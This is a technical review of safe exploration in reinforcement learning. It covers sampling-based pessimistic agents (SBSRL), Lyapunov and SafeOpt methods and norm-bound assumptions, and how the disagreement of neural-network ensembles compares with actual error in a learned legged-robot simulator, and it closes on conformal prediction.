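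Dong and colleagues propose ViOlin, an algorithm that provably approaches a local maximum, where no small change of action increases the reward much, rather than searching for the best action overall. It maximizes the predicted reward without optimism and trains its model to predict the reward's slope and curvature as well as its value. For two-layer networks, regret measured against a local maximum is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. With additional conditions that make the reward concave, the local maximum is also the global one and the regret is of order T^(7/8). These results require noise-free rewards.

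The lower bounds affect a pessimistic agent differently because its safety proof does not need the intervals to shrink. With a valid bound on the cost, the agent would stay safe even with this class of networks. But a narrow region of high cost could lie almost anywhere the agent has not been, so it could certify as safe only actions very close to those it has already tried.

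## Safe exploration with sampled models, from Gaussian processes to a race car

A pessimistic agent has to check each candidate policy against every model in its confidence set. For a robot with continuous states, this set is infinite, so the agent can't do this exactly. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues instead check each policy against a finite number of randomly drawn models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, has a safety proof when the models come from a Gaussian process. They also ran a version with five neural networks on a remote-controlled race car, but that version has no safety proof.

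### What the proof assumes

The agent learns in episodes of H steps, and its expected cost C(f, π) must stay within the limit d in every episode. The expectation averages over the noise and the starting state, so the cost of a single episode can exceed d. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 900 in the other has an expected cost of 9, which meets a limit of 10.

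The proof assumes Gaussian noise and requires the designer to supply a kernel, a number B and a rough first model μ₀, which can come from a simulator or earlier data. For each state coordinate, the difference between f and μ₀ must have a norm of at most B in the kernel's function space. At any state and action, f therefore differs from μ₀ by at most B times the prior standard deviation, so the agent starts with a bounded set of plausible models.

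Like other pessimistic agents, this one needs a safe starting policy. At least one policy must stay below the limit by some margin Δ under every model in the initial set.

### Drawing, clipping and tightening

SBSRL works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, draw M complete models from the Gaussian process prior.
2. After each episode, update the Gaussian process and clip every model to its confidence bounds. If a model predicts that a cart will be at 2.5 and the bounds are 1.8 and 2.2, the clipped prediction is 2.2.
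3. Lower the cost limit from d to d − m, where m is a safety margin.
4. Find the policies that cost at most d − m under all M models and also pass through enough uncertain states to be informative. Run the one with the highest predicted reward.

When no policy meets both conditions in step 4, exploration ends and the agent keeps the best policy that passes the cost test.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that passes the cost test in any episode has a true expected cost of at most d. Its proof needs one good model. Suppose that one of the M models, g, is within ζ of f in every coordinate, at every state and action. Then the two models give any policy nearly the same cost:

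|C(f, π) − C(g, π)| ≤ m = ζ √p H² c / s.

Here p is the number of state coordinates, c the largest possible cost per step and s the standard deviation of the noise. The noise appears in the denominator because two predictions that differ by much less than the noise lead to almost the same distribution of next states. If π passes the test, then

C(f, π) ≤ C(g, π) + m ≤ (d − m) + m = d.

The agent does not know which model is g, so it requires the policy to pass under all of them.

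One δ in the theorem covers the chance that no model is close to f. The other covers the chance that the confidence bounds are wrong, because clipping could then move the good model away from f. If f predicts 1.0, g predicts 1.02 and the bounds wrongly run from 0.5 to 0.8, clipping moves g to 0.8 and makes its error ten times as large. Vignola and colleagues point out that safety alone does not require clipping to the updated bounds, though their second theorem does.

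That theorem guarantees that SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes, of order Γ³/ε², where Γ is the information gain. The final policy's reward is within ε of the best that the agent can reach from a starting policy through a continuous series of policies that all stay below the limit by some margin. The agent may not find a better policy if reaching it would require passing through unsafe ones.

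### How many models the theorem needs

The required number of models depends on how likely a random draw is to be close to f. Consider one state coordinate, and suppose first that f equals μ₀. The probability that a draw stays within ζ of μ₀ everywhere is e^(−φ(ζ)), where φ is called the small-ball exponent and depends on the kernel. If f differs from μ₀ by a function of norm B, the probability falls by at most a further factor of e^(−B²/2). The p coordinates are independent draws, so their probabilities multiply. All M models miss f with probability at most δ if

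M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−p(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and an illustrative value of φ(ζ) = 3, a draw is close in one coordinate with probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.67%.

| State coordinates | Models required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 444 |
| 2 | 66,000 |
| 4 | 1.5 billion |
| 7 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The value φ(ζ) = 3 is optimistic, because keeping the margin m small enough requires a very small ζ. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the starting policy stays 10 below the limit. The margin must be smaller than 10, or the starting policy might fail the safety test. With one coordinate, m = 100,000 × ζ, so ζ must be below 0.0001. If the prior spread is 1, the probability that even a single value of a random draw falls that close to its target is less than 1 in 12,000. The exponent φ(ζ) is therefore at least 9.4, and the formula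 requires at least 277,000 models for one coordinate and more than 10²¹ for four.

Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. A likely reason is that it is enough for safety if one model gives the chosen policy a cost at least as high as the real one, even if no model is close to f everywhere. Suppose f were a random draw from the same distribution as the models. For a policy fixed in advance, each of the M + 1 functions would be equally likely to give the highest cost. The real cost would exceed all the others with probability 1/(M + 1), which is about 3% for 30 models and 17% for five. Even then, the policy might be within the limit.

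This argument is weaker than the theorem in two ways. First, it averages over possible environments, whereas the theorem holds for any fixed f that meets the assumptions. Second, the agent chooses its policy after drawing the models, so optimising for reward favours policies whose cost all M models underestimate.

### Pendulum and cart-pole

The first experiments used Gaussian processes with M = 30 on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The cost was the pendulum's angular speed in the first and the cart's distance from the centre in the second. Over five runs per task, SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and stayed within the limit in every episode. A baseline that checked the cost only under the mean model broke the limit in both tasks, which is good evidence that checking several models helps keep the cost within the limit.

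However, these runs did not follow the algorithm in the theorem. Thirty models satisfy the formula only if p(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) is at most 2.35, and with B = 2 the B²/2 term alone comes to 2 for a single coordinate. The planner also subtracted a fixed penalty when a policy broke the limit, instead of excluding that policy, and the experimenters set the exploration threshold by hand.

In the main runs, the agent also drew a fresh, independent sample from the Gaussian process posterior at every simulated step, instead of following one complete model through the episode. The paper states that the theory does not cover this shortcut. The shortcut can understate the risk because independent errors partly cancel. If the real cart drifts 0.1 units further than predicted at each of 100 steps, it ends up 10 units from its predicted position, whereas independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically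 add up to only about 1 unit.

A separate comparison suggests that the shortcut did little harm on these tasks. The method closest to the theorem, which uses complete models from the prior and repeated clipping, earned similar rewards and also had no violations in five runs. Drawing new complete models from the posterior after every episode led to small violations on the cart-pole task.

### Five networks and a race car

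The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so 25,000 points take about 15,600 times as much computation as 1,000. For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. A separate critic network estimates a policy's cost under each ensemble member, and all five estimates must be within the limit. If the estimates are 9, 11, 12, 14 and 19 and the limit is 15, the policy fails because of the 19, even though the average is 13.

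They tested this version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The networks first trained on a fixed dataset from a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy, because an untrained ensemble is usually badly calibrated. Each task had 25 online runs, five from each of five such starting points. SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout and earned more reward than the other safe methods. MBPO, a standard agent without pessimism, broke the limit on some tasks. On the cart-pole task, an ensemble of five was enough to stay safe, and larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

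The race car had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Its state has seven coordinates, and the agent set its two controls 60 times per second. Because of delays in the motors and the motion-tracking system, the agent used a window of the last five measurements and actions, 45 numbers in all. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. The agent started from 25,000 real transitions collected by a safe but slow policy and learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on the reward of the starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average of the cost estimates had higher costs during training.

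The small number of runs limits what these results can show about a guarantee for a whole run. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability per run is 63% for three runs and 11% for 25. The 25 simulated runs also shared five starting points, so they contain less information than 25 independent runs.

Vignola and colleagues call the neural version an empirical heuristic and state that it does not inherit the theorems. It loses most of the proof:

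| Step in the proof | Gaussian process theorem | Five-network version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible models | Include f, because of the bound B | No bound on how far f is from the networks |
| A model close to f | Present with probability 1 − δ | No guarantee that any member is close |
| Confidence bounds | Hold everywhere with probability 1 − δ | Disagreement among members, with no proven coverage |
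| Safety margin | Follows from ζ | No ζ from which to calculate it |
| Cost of a policy | Exact under each model | A trained critic's estimate |
| Cost limit | An exact constraint | An approximate optimization method |
| Starting policy | Safe under every plausible model | Learned from earlier data |

The most serious loss is the assurance that at least one model is close to f, and adding ensemble members may not restore it. Draws from a Gaussian process prior are independent and spread over all plausible functions, so a large enough number will include one near f. Ensemble members train on the same data and can all be wrong in the same way, as in Young's hidden-bit problem, so a hundred of them may be no safer than five. Separately, even if one network matched f exactly, the learned critic could still underestimate the cost of an unsafe policy.

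### Where earlier theorems end and networks begin

Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 algorithm uses a neural network without weakening its safety proof. They define safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. The proof uses an energy-like Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers v throughout the region where v is at most some value c, the system never leaves that region and eventually reaches the goal.

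Since the agent does not know f, it checks whether v falls even in the worst case. It divides the states into a grid and requires at each grid point that

v(predicted next state) + L β σ < v(current state) − (allowance for the gaps in the grid),

where L limits how fast v can change. If v is 1.00 now and 0.90 at the predicted next state, the uncertainty term is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.03, the point passes because 0.95 is less than 0.97.

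The uncertainty estimate σ comes from a Gaussian process, and the policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The proof requires only that the network's output have a limit on how quickly it can change with the state, which the designer can calculate from the weights. In the experiment, the agent improved a simulated pendulum's controller over 50 measurements without letting the pendulum fall, although its first model had the wrong mass and no friction.

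The experiment still departed from the joint guarantee, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals too conservative and fixed β at 2. They say this makes the condition hold with high probability for each state separately instead of for all states at once. The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per coordinate, a pendulum with two coordinates needs 10,000 points and a car with seven needs 10¹⁴.

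*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends safe exploration to larger problems. Its agent plans optimistically about what it can learn and pessimistically about safety. If the model is well calibrated and the dynamics and constraints meet regularity assumptions, the agent provably stays safe and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. For high-dimensional tasks, such as control from camera images, ActSafe uses a separate practical variant. According to Vignola and colleagues, practical versions of this approach replace the worst-case search over models with heuristics and so lose the guarantee. On the pendulum task, SBSRL learned faster than ActSafe, which spends its first episodes exploring without regard to reward.

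SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, relies more on the starting policy. The agent tries a new policy while keeping a running total of its cost. Before each action, it adds to this total a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the starting policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent switches to the starting policy. With a limit of 15 and a cost so far of 6, the agent goes ahead if the estimate is 7 and switches if it is 10.

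This design needs a valid cost bound only for the familiar starting policy, whereas SBSRL needs one for every new policy it runs. But the bound must hold in any state the new policy has led the agent to, and the starting policy may never have visited those states.

The pessimistic estimate adds λσ to the cost of every step. The safety theorem gives a formula for λ that assumes a well-calibrated model and a known B. With a discount factor of 0.99, one state coordinate, β = 2, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step, λ is 3,960. A spread σ of 0.001 would then add almost 4 to the cost of each step, nearly four times the largest real cost. An agent this cautious would hand over to the starting policy almost immediately.

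In the neural version, σ is the standard deviation across an ensemble. Wendl and colleagues treated λ as a setting in one cart-pole experiment, where raising it made the agent respect the limit more consistently but earn less reward. They tested the algorithm in simulation and on the same kind of race car, starting from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five runs, the car stayed within its limit and ended with about twice the reward of the starting policy. In simulation, the agent also stayed safe when random disturbances changed its actions by up to an eighth of their full range, although the theorem assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state.

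Wendl and colleagues write that their experiments validate their theoretical guarantees in practice. The results support the design, especially the early switch to a trusted policy. But the experiments use an ensemble that may not satisfy the theorem's central assumption, so they test an algorithm related to the one the theorem covers. A cautious starting policy could also explain much of the safety, since it can keep costs low even when the error bars are wrong.

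### When the norm bound is a guess

The Gaussian process guarantees have a practical weakness of their own, because the designer must know B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied this problem in SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best settings of a system, such as a robot's controller, without trying unsafe ones. SafeOpt expands a set of safe settings step by step, using lower confidence bounds from a Gaussian process. The multiplier in these bounds has the form

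β = B + (a term for noise and the amount of data).

Theorists understand the norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to calculate a bound on it from what engineers usually know. An engineer may know how quickly a motor's temperature can rise, but many functions with the same maximum slope have very different norms. A finite set of measurements can show that B is too small but never that it is large enough, because a steep drop in f requires a large norm, and the agent learns about the drop only if it measures on both sides of it. For example, with a standard smooth kernel of prior spread 1, if f falls from 0.1 to −0.1 over a tenth of the kernel's length scale (the distance over which values are strongly correlated), its norm must be at least 2. If the same fall happens over a hundredth of the length scale, the norm must be at least 20.

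Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had set β by a rule of thumb, such as β = 2 or β = 3. To measure the consequences, they took 100 random functions with a norm of 10, generated 10,000 noisy datasets from each, and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each dataset. With β = 2, the function left the confidence interval at one or more points in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied greatly between functions.

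They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function that they had built in the same way:

| How they set β | Runs with an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with a guessed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

The last two rows used δ = 0.01, which would allow about 100 failures. The proof is therefore sound when its assumption holds, but with a wrong guess for B, failures were more than 13 times as frequent as the stated limit allows. These were favourable conditions, with a one-dimensional input and the correct kernel. In practice, designers usually also fit the kernel's length scale to the data, and with the wrong length scale f may not have a finite norm.

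Choosing a very large B is not a good solution, because it widens the intervals and can leave SafeOpt unable to certify any new setting. Fiedler and colleagues add that without a way to estimate the norm, nobody can tell which values of B count as large.

The choice of B matters even more in SBSRL than in SafeOpt. SafeOpt adds B to the multiplier, so making B four times as large widens the intervals by at most a factor of four. SBSRL's formula for M, the number of models, has B² in an exponent. With one coordinate and φ(ζ) = 3, a B of 2.5 requires about 1,400 models, whereas a B of 10 requires about 3 × 10²³. A larger B also enlarges the set of initially plausible models, and there may be no policy that is safe under all of them.

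*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, as long as safety depends on a numerical norm bound, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. Other researchers try to estimate the bound from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during learning and assumes only that the norm is finite. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Estimating the bound improves on guessing it, but any such proof still needs some assumption, because a function with a larger norm can always pass through the same measurements.

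Fiedler and colleagues instead remove the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, requires a limit L on how steeply the safety value can change and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at one setting, it declares another setting safe if

y − E − L × (distance between the settings) ≥ the safety threshold.

If the threshold is 0, y is 1.0, E is 0.1 and L is 2, every setting within a distance of 0.45 is safe. This is certain if L and E are correct, and engineers can often justify such limits from physical knowledge. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next. LoSBO is not proven to find the best setting, but it outperformed a version of SafeOpt with valid intervals on several kinds of test function.

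Because the safety proof does not depend on the Gaussian process, a neural network could replace it without weakening the guarantee. But the rule is difficult to apply to neural policies. If a policy has 10,000 weights, changing each by 0.01 moves the policy a distance of 1, well outside the safe radius in the example. The agent could then certify only policies almost identical to ones it had already run.

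## Ensemble disagreement compared with actual error on a walking robot

Researchers have mostly judged neural ensembles in control by the reward and cost of the agents that use them, which does not show how closely the disagreement among five networks matches their actual error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares the two for RWM-U, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. RWM-U lowers the reward wherever its ensemble disagrees, much as SOOPER raises the cost.

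### The disagreement penalty

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) presents RWM-U, a model for training a walking policy from a fixed recording, without a physics simulator or further trials. The robot, ANYmal D, has twelve joints and receives commands 50 times per second. A recurrent network, the trunk, condenses the last 32 states and commands into one list of numbers. Five small networks, the heads, each use that list to predict the next state, which consists of 45 numbers such as the body's speed and the joint angles. The average of the five predictions is the simulated next state, and their disagreement u is the uncertainty estimate.

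The policy trains on imagined walks of 100 steps, or two seconds, with the reward

r − λu.

The penalty discourages the policy from visiting states where simulator errors inflate its reward. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the simulator but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With λ at 1 the robot walked, and at 2 or above it mostly stood still. Li and colleagues also trained a policy on data from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware.

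They write that the disagreement follows the trend of the prediction error closely enough to serve as a "trust metric". They do not claim that it yields intervals with a stated coverage. But the penalty comes from MOPO, a 2020 method whose theory depends on the size of the uncertainty estimate. If the penalty always outweighs the effect of the model's one-step error, the penalized reward in the simulator is a lower bound on the real reward. Singh therefore asks whether the disagreement is larger where the error is larger, and whether it is large enough for that bound to hold.

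### Twenty trajectories

Li and colleagues released one trained model and ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. Singh cut each episode into two trajectories of 400 steps. The resulting sample of 20 is small, but the trajectories do not overlap, so its size is not inflated. For each trajectory, the model read the first 32 steps and predicted the other 368 from its own output and the recorded commands.

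One-sigma coverage is the share of predicted numbers whose error is no larger than the spread. For a calibrated Gaussian estimate it is 68%. The released model fell far short:

| Steps predicted | One-sigma coverage | Factor on the spread that would give 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 42 |

The calibrated-model condition concerns predictions one step ahead, so the first row matters most for the theorems. In that row, β would have to be 6.6 just to reach 68% coverage on average, and the condition requires coverage at all states and actions at once. The recorded outcomes may contain some noise, in which case the shortfall for the noise-free dynamics is somewhat smaller.

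The release does not record which data trained the model, so the training data may have included these 20 trajectories. Singh therefore also trained new models, leaving out two episodes at a time until every episode had served as test data. On the held-out episodes, the average one-step error was 3.8 times the average spread, whereas a calibrated Gaussian would give 0.8. These models were trained on only about 0.13% of the data that Li and colleagues used.

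The ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors much better than it estimated their size. Over the first 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because errors grow along any simulated walk and a step counter would also correlate with them. But disagreement ranked errors better than the counter did at every length from 8 steps on. The linear correlation over all 368 steps was 0.61, and it fell to 0.42 when Singh held both the trajectory and the step number constant. Disagreement therefore contains information about which states are hard to predict, though less than 0.90 suggests.

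These results come from a simulated recording of one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, so the exact factors probably differ for other systems. The causes Singh identifies are more general because they follow from how the ensemble works.

### One trunk and one history

The five heads share a trunk that holds 89% of each member's parameters, so their disagreement can depend only on information the trunk keeps. If the trunk's output is the same for a firm foothold and a slipping foot, each head makes the same prediction in both cases. The disagreement is then also the same, even if the error is much larger when the foot slips. Bootstrapped DQN also uses separate heads on a shared trunk.

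The second cause is that the simulator in the released evaluation code gives every head the average prediction as its next input. Suppose five heads predict that the robot advances by 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 cm per step, while it really advances by 1.03 cm. After one step, the error of the average is 0.03 cm and the spread is 0.014 cm, so the error is about twice the spread. After 100 steps, the error has grown to 3 cm. But all five heads started the last step from the same simulated position, so their spread is still 0.014 cm, and the error is more than 200 times as large.

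If each head instead continues from its own predictions, the heads end up between 98 and 102 cm, with a spread of 1.4 cm. The error is again about twice the spread. When Singh ran the released model this way, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The change closed about three quarters of the gap between error and spread on a logarithmic scale, which is like reducing an error-to-spread ratio of 33 to about 2.4.

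This second cause weakens Li and colleagues' claim, added in a later version of their paper, that uncertainty propagates effectively over long horizons. It does less harm to the penalty and to H-UCRL's planner, because both need only the one-step error at each state the policy visits. Singh also notes that the released code for training policies follows a single head in each imagined walk, but did not test that version.

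Separating the trunks gave a small further improvement. With each member following its own predictions, coverage on unseen episodes was 42% for five heads on one trunk and 48% for three separately trained networks. But separate networks also have more parameters in total, and when Singh matched the total size, the improvement was too small to confirm in the experiment. The effect of the shared trunk alone therefore remains uncertain.

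### Errors that all members share

All five heads in the example underestimate the robot's speed. Running them separately makes their spread grow at the right rate but does not reveal this shared error, just as disagreement did not reveal the error in Young's hidden-bit problem.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* how training can produce such an error even when the network is flexible enough to represent the truth. They fitted an ensemble to a curve with rapid oscillations and almost no noise on the left, and a simple shape with a lot of noise on the right. Regularization, which keeps networks from fitting their data too closely, made the members smooth over the oscillations. The members all learned nearly the same wrong curve, so their disagreement was low where their error was high. The networks also estimated the noise level, and they overestimated it on the left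 because the misfit was counted as noise.

Each of RWM-U's heads predicts a variance, which could in principle keep the total interval wide, but the training loss is smallest when that variance is zero, by the same mechanism as in Osband and colleagues' zero-variance lemma. In the released model, the standard deviations predicted by the heads were 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error, and the penalty does not use them.

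### Rescaling the spread

A single factor cannot correct the long predictions, because the factor they need grows from 6.6 to 42 as the predictions get longer. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This simple form of recalibration resembles conformal prediction, which also builds intervals from the errors on held-out data.

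On the released model, one-sigma coverage came within ten points of 68% at every length. Two-sigma coverage over 100 steps was only 84% instead of 95%, so errors beyond two sigma were more than three times as common as expected. The errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large errors are more common than the typical error suggests. Twenty trajectories are too few to measure the much rarer errors that matter for uniform coverage.

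Rescaling worked less reliably on Singh's own models and unseen episodes. Pooled over all test episodes, coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target. But when each fitted factor was tested separately on one held-out unit at one length, only 72 of 180 tests were calibrated. Pooled coverage was close to the target because intervals that were too wide in some tests offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

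### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) divides epistemic uncertainty into three parts: the gap between the best available model and reality, the variation from the training procedure (such as random starting weights and the order of the data), and the variation from the particular dataset drawn. Networks trained on the same data with different random starts show only the variation from the training procedure.

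How much they miss depends on the task. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) trained classifiers on many randomly reweighted copies of a dataset, with several random starts for each copy. This let them separate the variation between copies from the variation between starts, and compare both with an ordinary ensemble trained on the full data.

| Task | Data variation relative to training variation | Ensemble's estimate relative to training variation | Rank correlation of the ensemble's estimate with training variation |
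|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training randomness was the larger of the two parts in all four tasks, and the ordinary ensemble measured it well. The ensemble captured roughly 54% to 78% of the two parts combined. Jain and Bates conclude that this explains why ensembles work well in practice. Their theory assumes that the network can represent the truth and that the dataset is large, so their total leaves out errors that all the networks share.

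Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, found a different balance when small networks predicted a number instead of a class. On a protein dataset, the variation from the data was the larger part when there were fewer than about 5,000 examples. Dataset size cannot fully explain the difference, since the skin-lesion task had only 900 training images. The kind of task and network probably matter too.

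They also used an unusually strict test of coverage that checks each input separately, so intervals that are too wide at one input cannot compensate for narrow ones at another. To have a known true function, they fitted a different kind of model, a random forest, to each of eight real datasets and treated it as the truth. They then generated 100 new datasets from each forest, trained new networks on each dataset, and counted how often the 80% interval contained the true value at every test input.

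For an ordinary ensemble of five, the root-mean-square difference between coverage and 80% ranged from 8 to 37 percentage points across datasets. On a concrete-strength dataset, the difference was 29 points. A standard bootstrap did worse, at 57 points. Its members are trained on fewer distinct examples and predict less accurately.

Sluijterman and colleagues propose a method that keeps the original ensemble and measures the missing variation separately. Each network generates artificial outcomes from its own predictions and repeats the last 30% of its training on them. The change in its predictions shows how much they depend on the particular data. The method reduced the difference on the concrete data from 29 to 16 points and improved coverage on seven of the eight datasets, but required about 30% more training.

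The concrete data also show why adding the missing variation is not enough. By their estimates, the training procedure contributes a variance of 6.45 and the data contribute 6.02. Averaging five networks divides only the first part by five, so the variance of the average is

6.02 + 6.45/5 = 7.31.

The ensemble's disagreement has a variance of 6.45, which is close to the correct value. It leaves out the variation from the data but counts the training variation in full, and the two mistakes nearly cancel. Yet the ensemble's intervals were often wrong, so much of the remaining problem is probably error that the members share. Sluijterman and colleagues found large shared errors at some inputs of another dataset, and their proof that the new intervals are wide enough assumes there are none.

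Jiménez and colleagues similarly found that bootstrapped ensembles underestimated the full variation between networks. They measured that variation directly by training networks on 20 fresh datasets with ten random starts each. They advise treating estimates from such ensembles as lower bounds in safety-critical applications, but a pessimistic agent needs an upper bound.

### Ensembles of ensembles

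Making the members larger does not reliably help either. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied ensembles in which each member is an average of several networks. If the predictions of single networks have a spread of s, averages of M independent networks have a spread of about s/√M. With 64 networks per member, the spread shrinks to about an eighth at every input, regardless of the error there.

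In a test with four data points on a curve, the disagreement among ten such members shrank across the whole range, including far from the data, as each grew from 1 network to 64. Kirsch then regrouped 24 image classifiers from 24 members of one network each to two members of twelve each. The members disagreed less on images from an unfamiliar dataset, and their disagreement became slightly worse at separating those images from familiar ones.

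Kirsch suggests that a wide network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones, which could explain why Fellaji and colleagues found that larger networks appear more certain. Kirsch used different weight masks to split one wide network, trained on handwritten digits, into ten parts. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks, though Kirsch notes that this result does not prove the explanation.

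Greater width does not have to remove disagreement completely. The members of the infinitely wide ensembles that Zanger and colleagues analysed still disagree away from the data. Kirsch also relates the effect to the neural tangent kernel and argues that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, but these ensembles are a counterexample, so the claim is not true in general. A designer who enlarges a network should still expect to need a new β.

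### When the right order is enough

Exploration bonuses and penalties sometimes only need the spreads to be in the right order. If an agent collects data wherever the spread is largest, making every spread six times too small does not change its choice. If the agent adds λσ to the reward, a larger λ compensates for spreads that are all too small by the same factor.

Ranking errors correctly is no longer enough when the agent adds up penalties along a path. Suppose one route has errors of 2 and 2 and another has errors of 1 and 4. The ensemble's spread is 0.1 for an error of 1, 0.8 for an error of 2 and 1.0 for an error of 4, so it ranks every step correctly. But the spreads add up to 1.6 on the first route and 1.1 on the second, so the agent prefers the second route, although its total error is 5 instead of 4.

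The penalty weight λ also has to suit the particular ensemble, because doubling every spread has the same effect as doubling λ. Li and colleagues found that changing λ from 1 to 2 made the difference between a robot that walked and one that stood still. They say that λ needs careful tuning.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh's second study, trained policies, which *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* did not, and tested them in a separate physics model. While a trusted policy walked in each simulator, the heads of Singh's newly trained simulators disagreed 2.3 to 4.4 times as much as those of the released one. With the original penalty weight, a policy trained in one of the new simulators learned to end its imagined walks after a single step, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. Singh had also scaled the training data badly and stopped training early,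 so the penalty may not be the only cause of the failure. But an agent that retrains its ensemble after every episode may face the same shift in scale many times.

The relative size of the disagreements was useful for comparing simulators. Singh made 18 slightly altered copies of the released model and trained policies in each. Across the copies and the original, the heads' disagreement while a trusted policy walked gave a ranking that correlated at about 0.8 with the ranking by policy quality. Ranking the simulators by prediction error eight steps ahead partly reversed the policy-quality order. All 19 simulators come from the same model, so the disagreement may simply measure how far each copy had moved from the original.

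Disagreement worked less well as an alarm during a simulated walk. Singh let the simulator replace its predicted state with the recorded one a limited number of times. Making these corrections whenever a rescaled disagreement signal was high gave larger errors than making them at regular intervals.

### Why a safety limit needs the scale

An agent uses a bonus to compare options with one another, but it has to compare a safety bound with a fixed limit. Suppose three policies each have an estimated cost of 6, and the limit is 10. Their spreads are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their real costs are 8, 11 and 14. The errors are 2, 5 and 8, in the same order as the spreads. With β = 2, the upper bounds are 6.4, 7.0 and 7.6, so a pessimistic agent permits all three policies, and two of them break the limit. With β = 10, the upper bounds equal the real costs, and the agent permits only the first policy.

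The designer could search for the right β by trial and error, as Li and colleagues did for λ. A poor λ lowers the reward or makes some training runs fail. On a real robot, the clearest sign that β is too small is that the policy breaks the limit, which the guarantee was supposed to prevent. The search is safe only in a simulator or on recorded data, and only if these include the dangerous situations.

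None of the 10,000 rows in the released recording contains a fall, and Li and colleagues' data from the physical robot also came from a policy that did not fall. A multiplier fitted to such data describes the errors of steady walking. The failed policies in Singh's second study reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the trusted policy. Sluijterman and colleagues warn against relying on confidence intervals where data are sparse, even with their improved method, because the assumptions behind the intervals fail there.

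## Conformal prediction when the agent chooses its own data

Conformal prediction, which Singh's rescaling resembles, comes with a proof that its intervals reach a stated coverage. The proof holds for any model, including any neural network, but it relies on an assumption about the data that an agent violates when it learns by acting.

### From held-out errors to an interval

Split conformal prediction is the simplest version. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rule for choosing the width:

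1. Set aside n calibration points and train the model on the rest.
2. Compute the model's absolute error at each calibration point and sort the errors.
3. For coverage of 1 − α, take the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new input, report the prediction ± q.

Suppose a network predicts how far a small robot car rolls after braking, and its nine held-out errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 3.2 cm. For 80% coverage the rank is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest error, 1.9 cm. If the network predicts 12 cm, the interval runs from 10.1 to 13.9 cm.

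The proof requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It exceeds 1.9 cm only at rank nine or ten, so the interval misses with probability 2/10.

A poor network produces wide intervals, but they are still valid. The designer can also divide each error by the ensemble's spread σ before sorting. The interval becomes the prediction ± qσ, where q is a confidence multiplier β computed from data.

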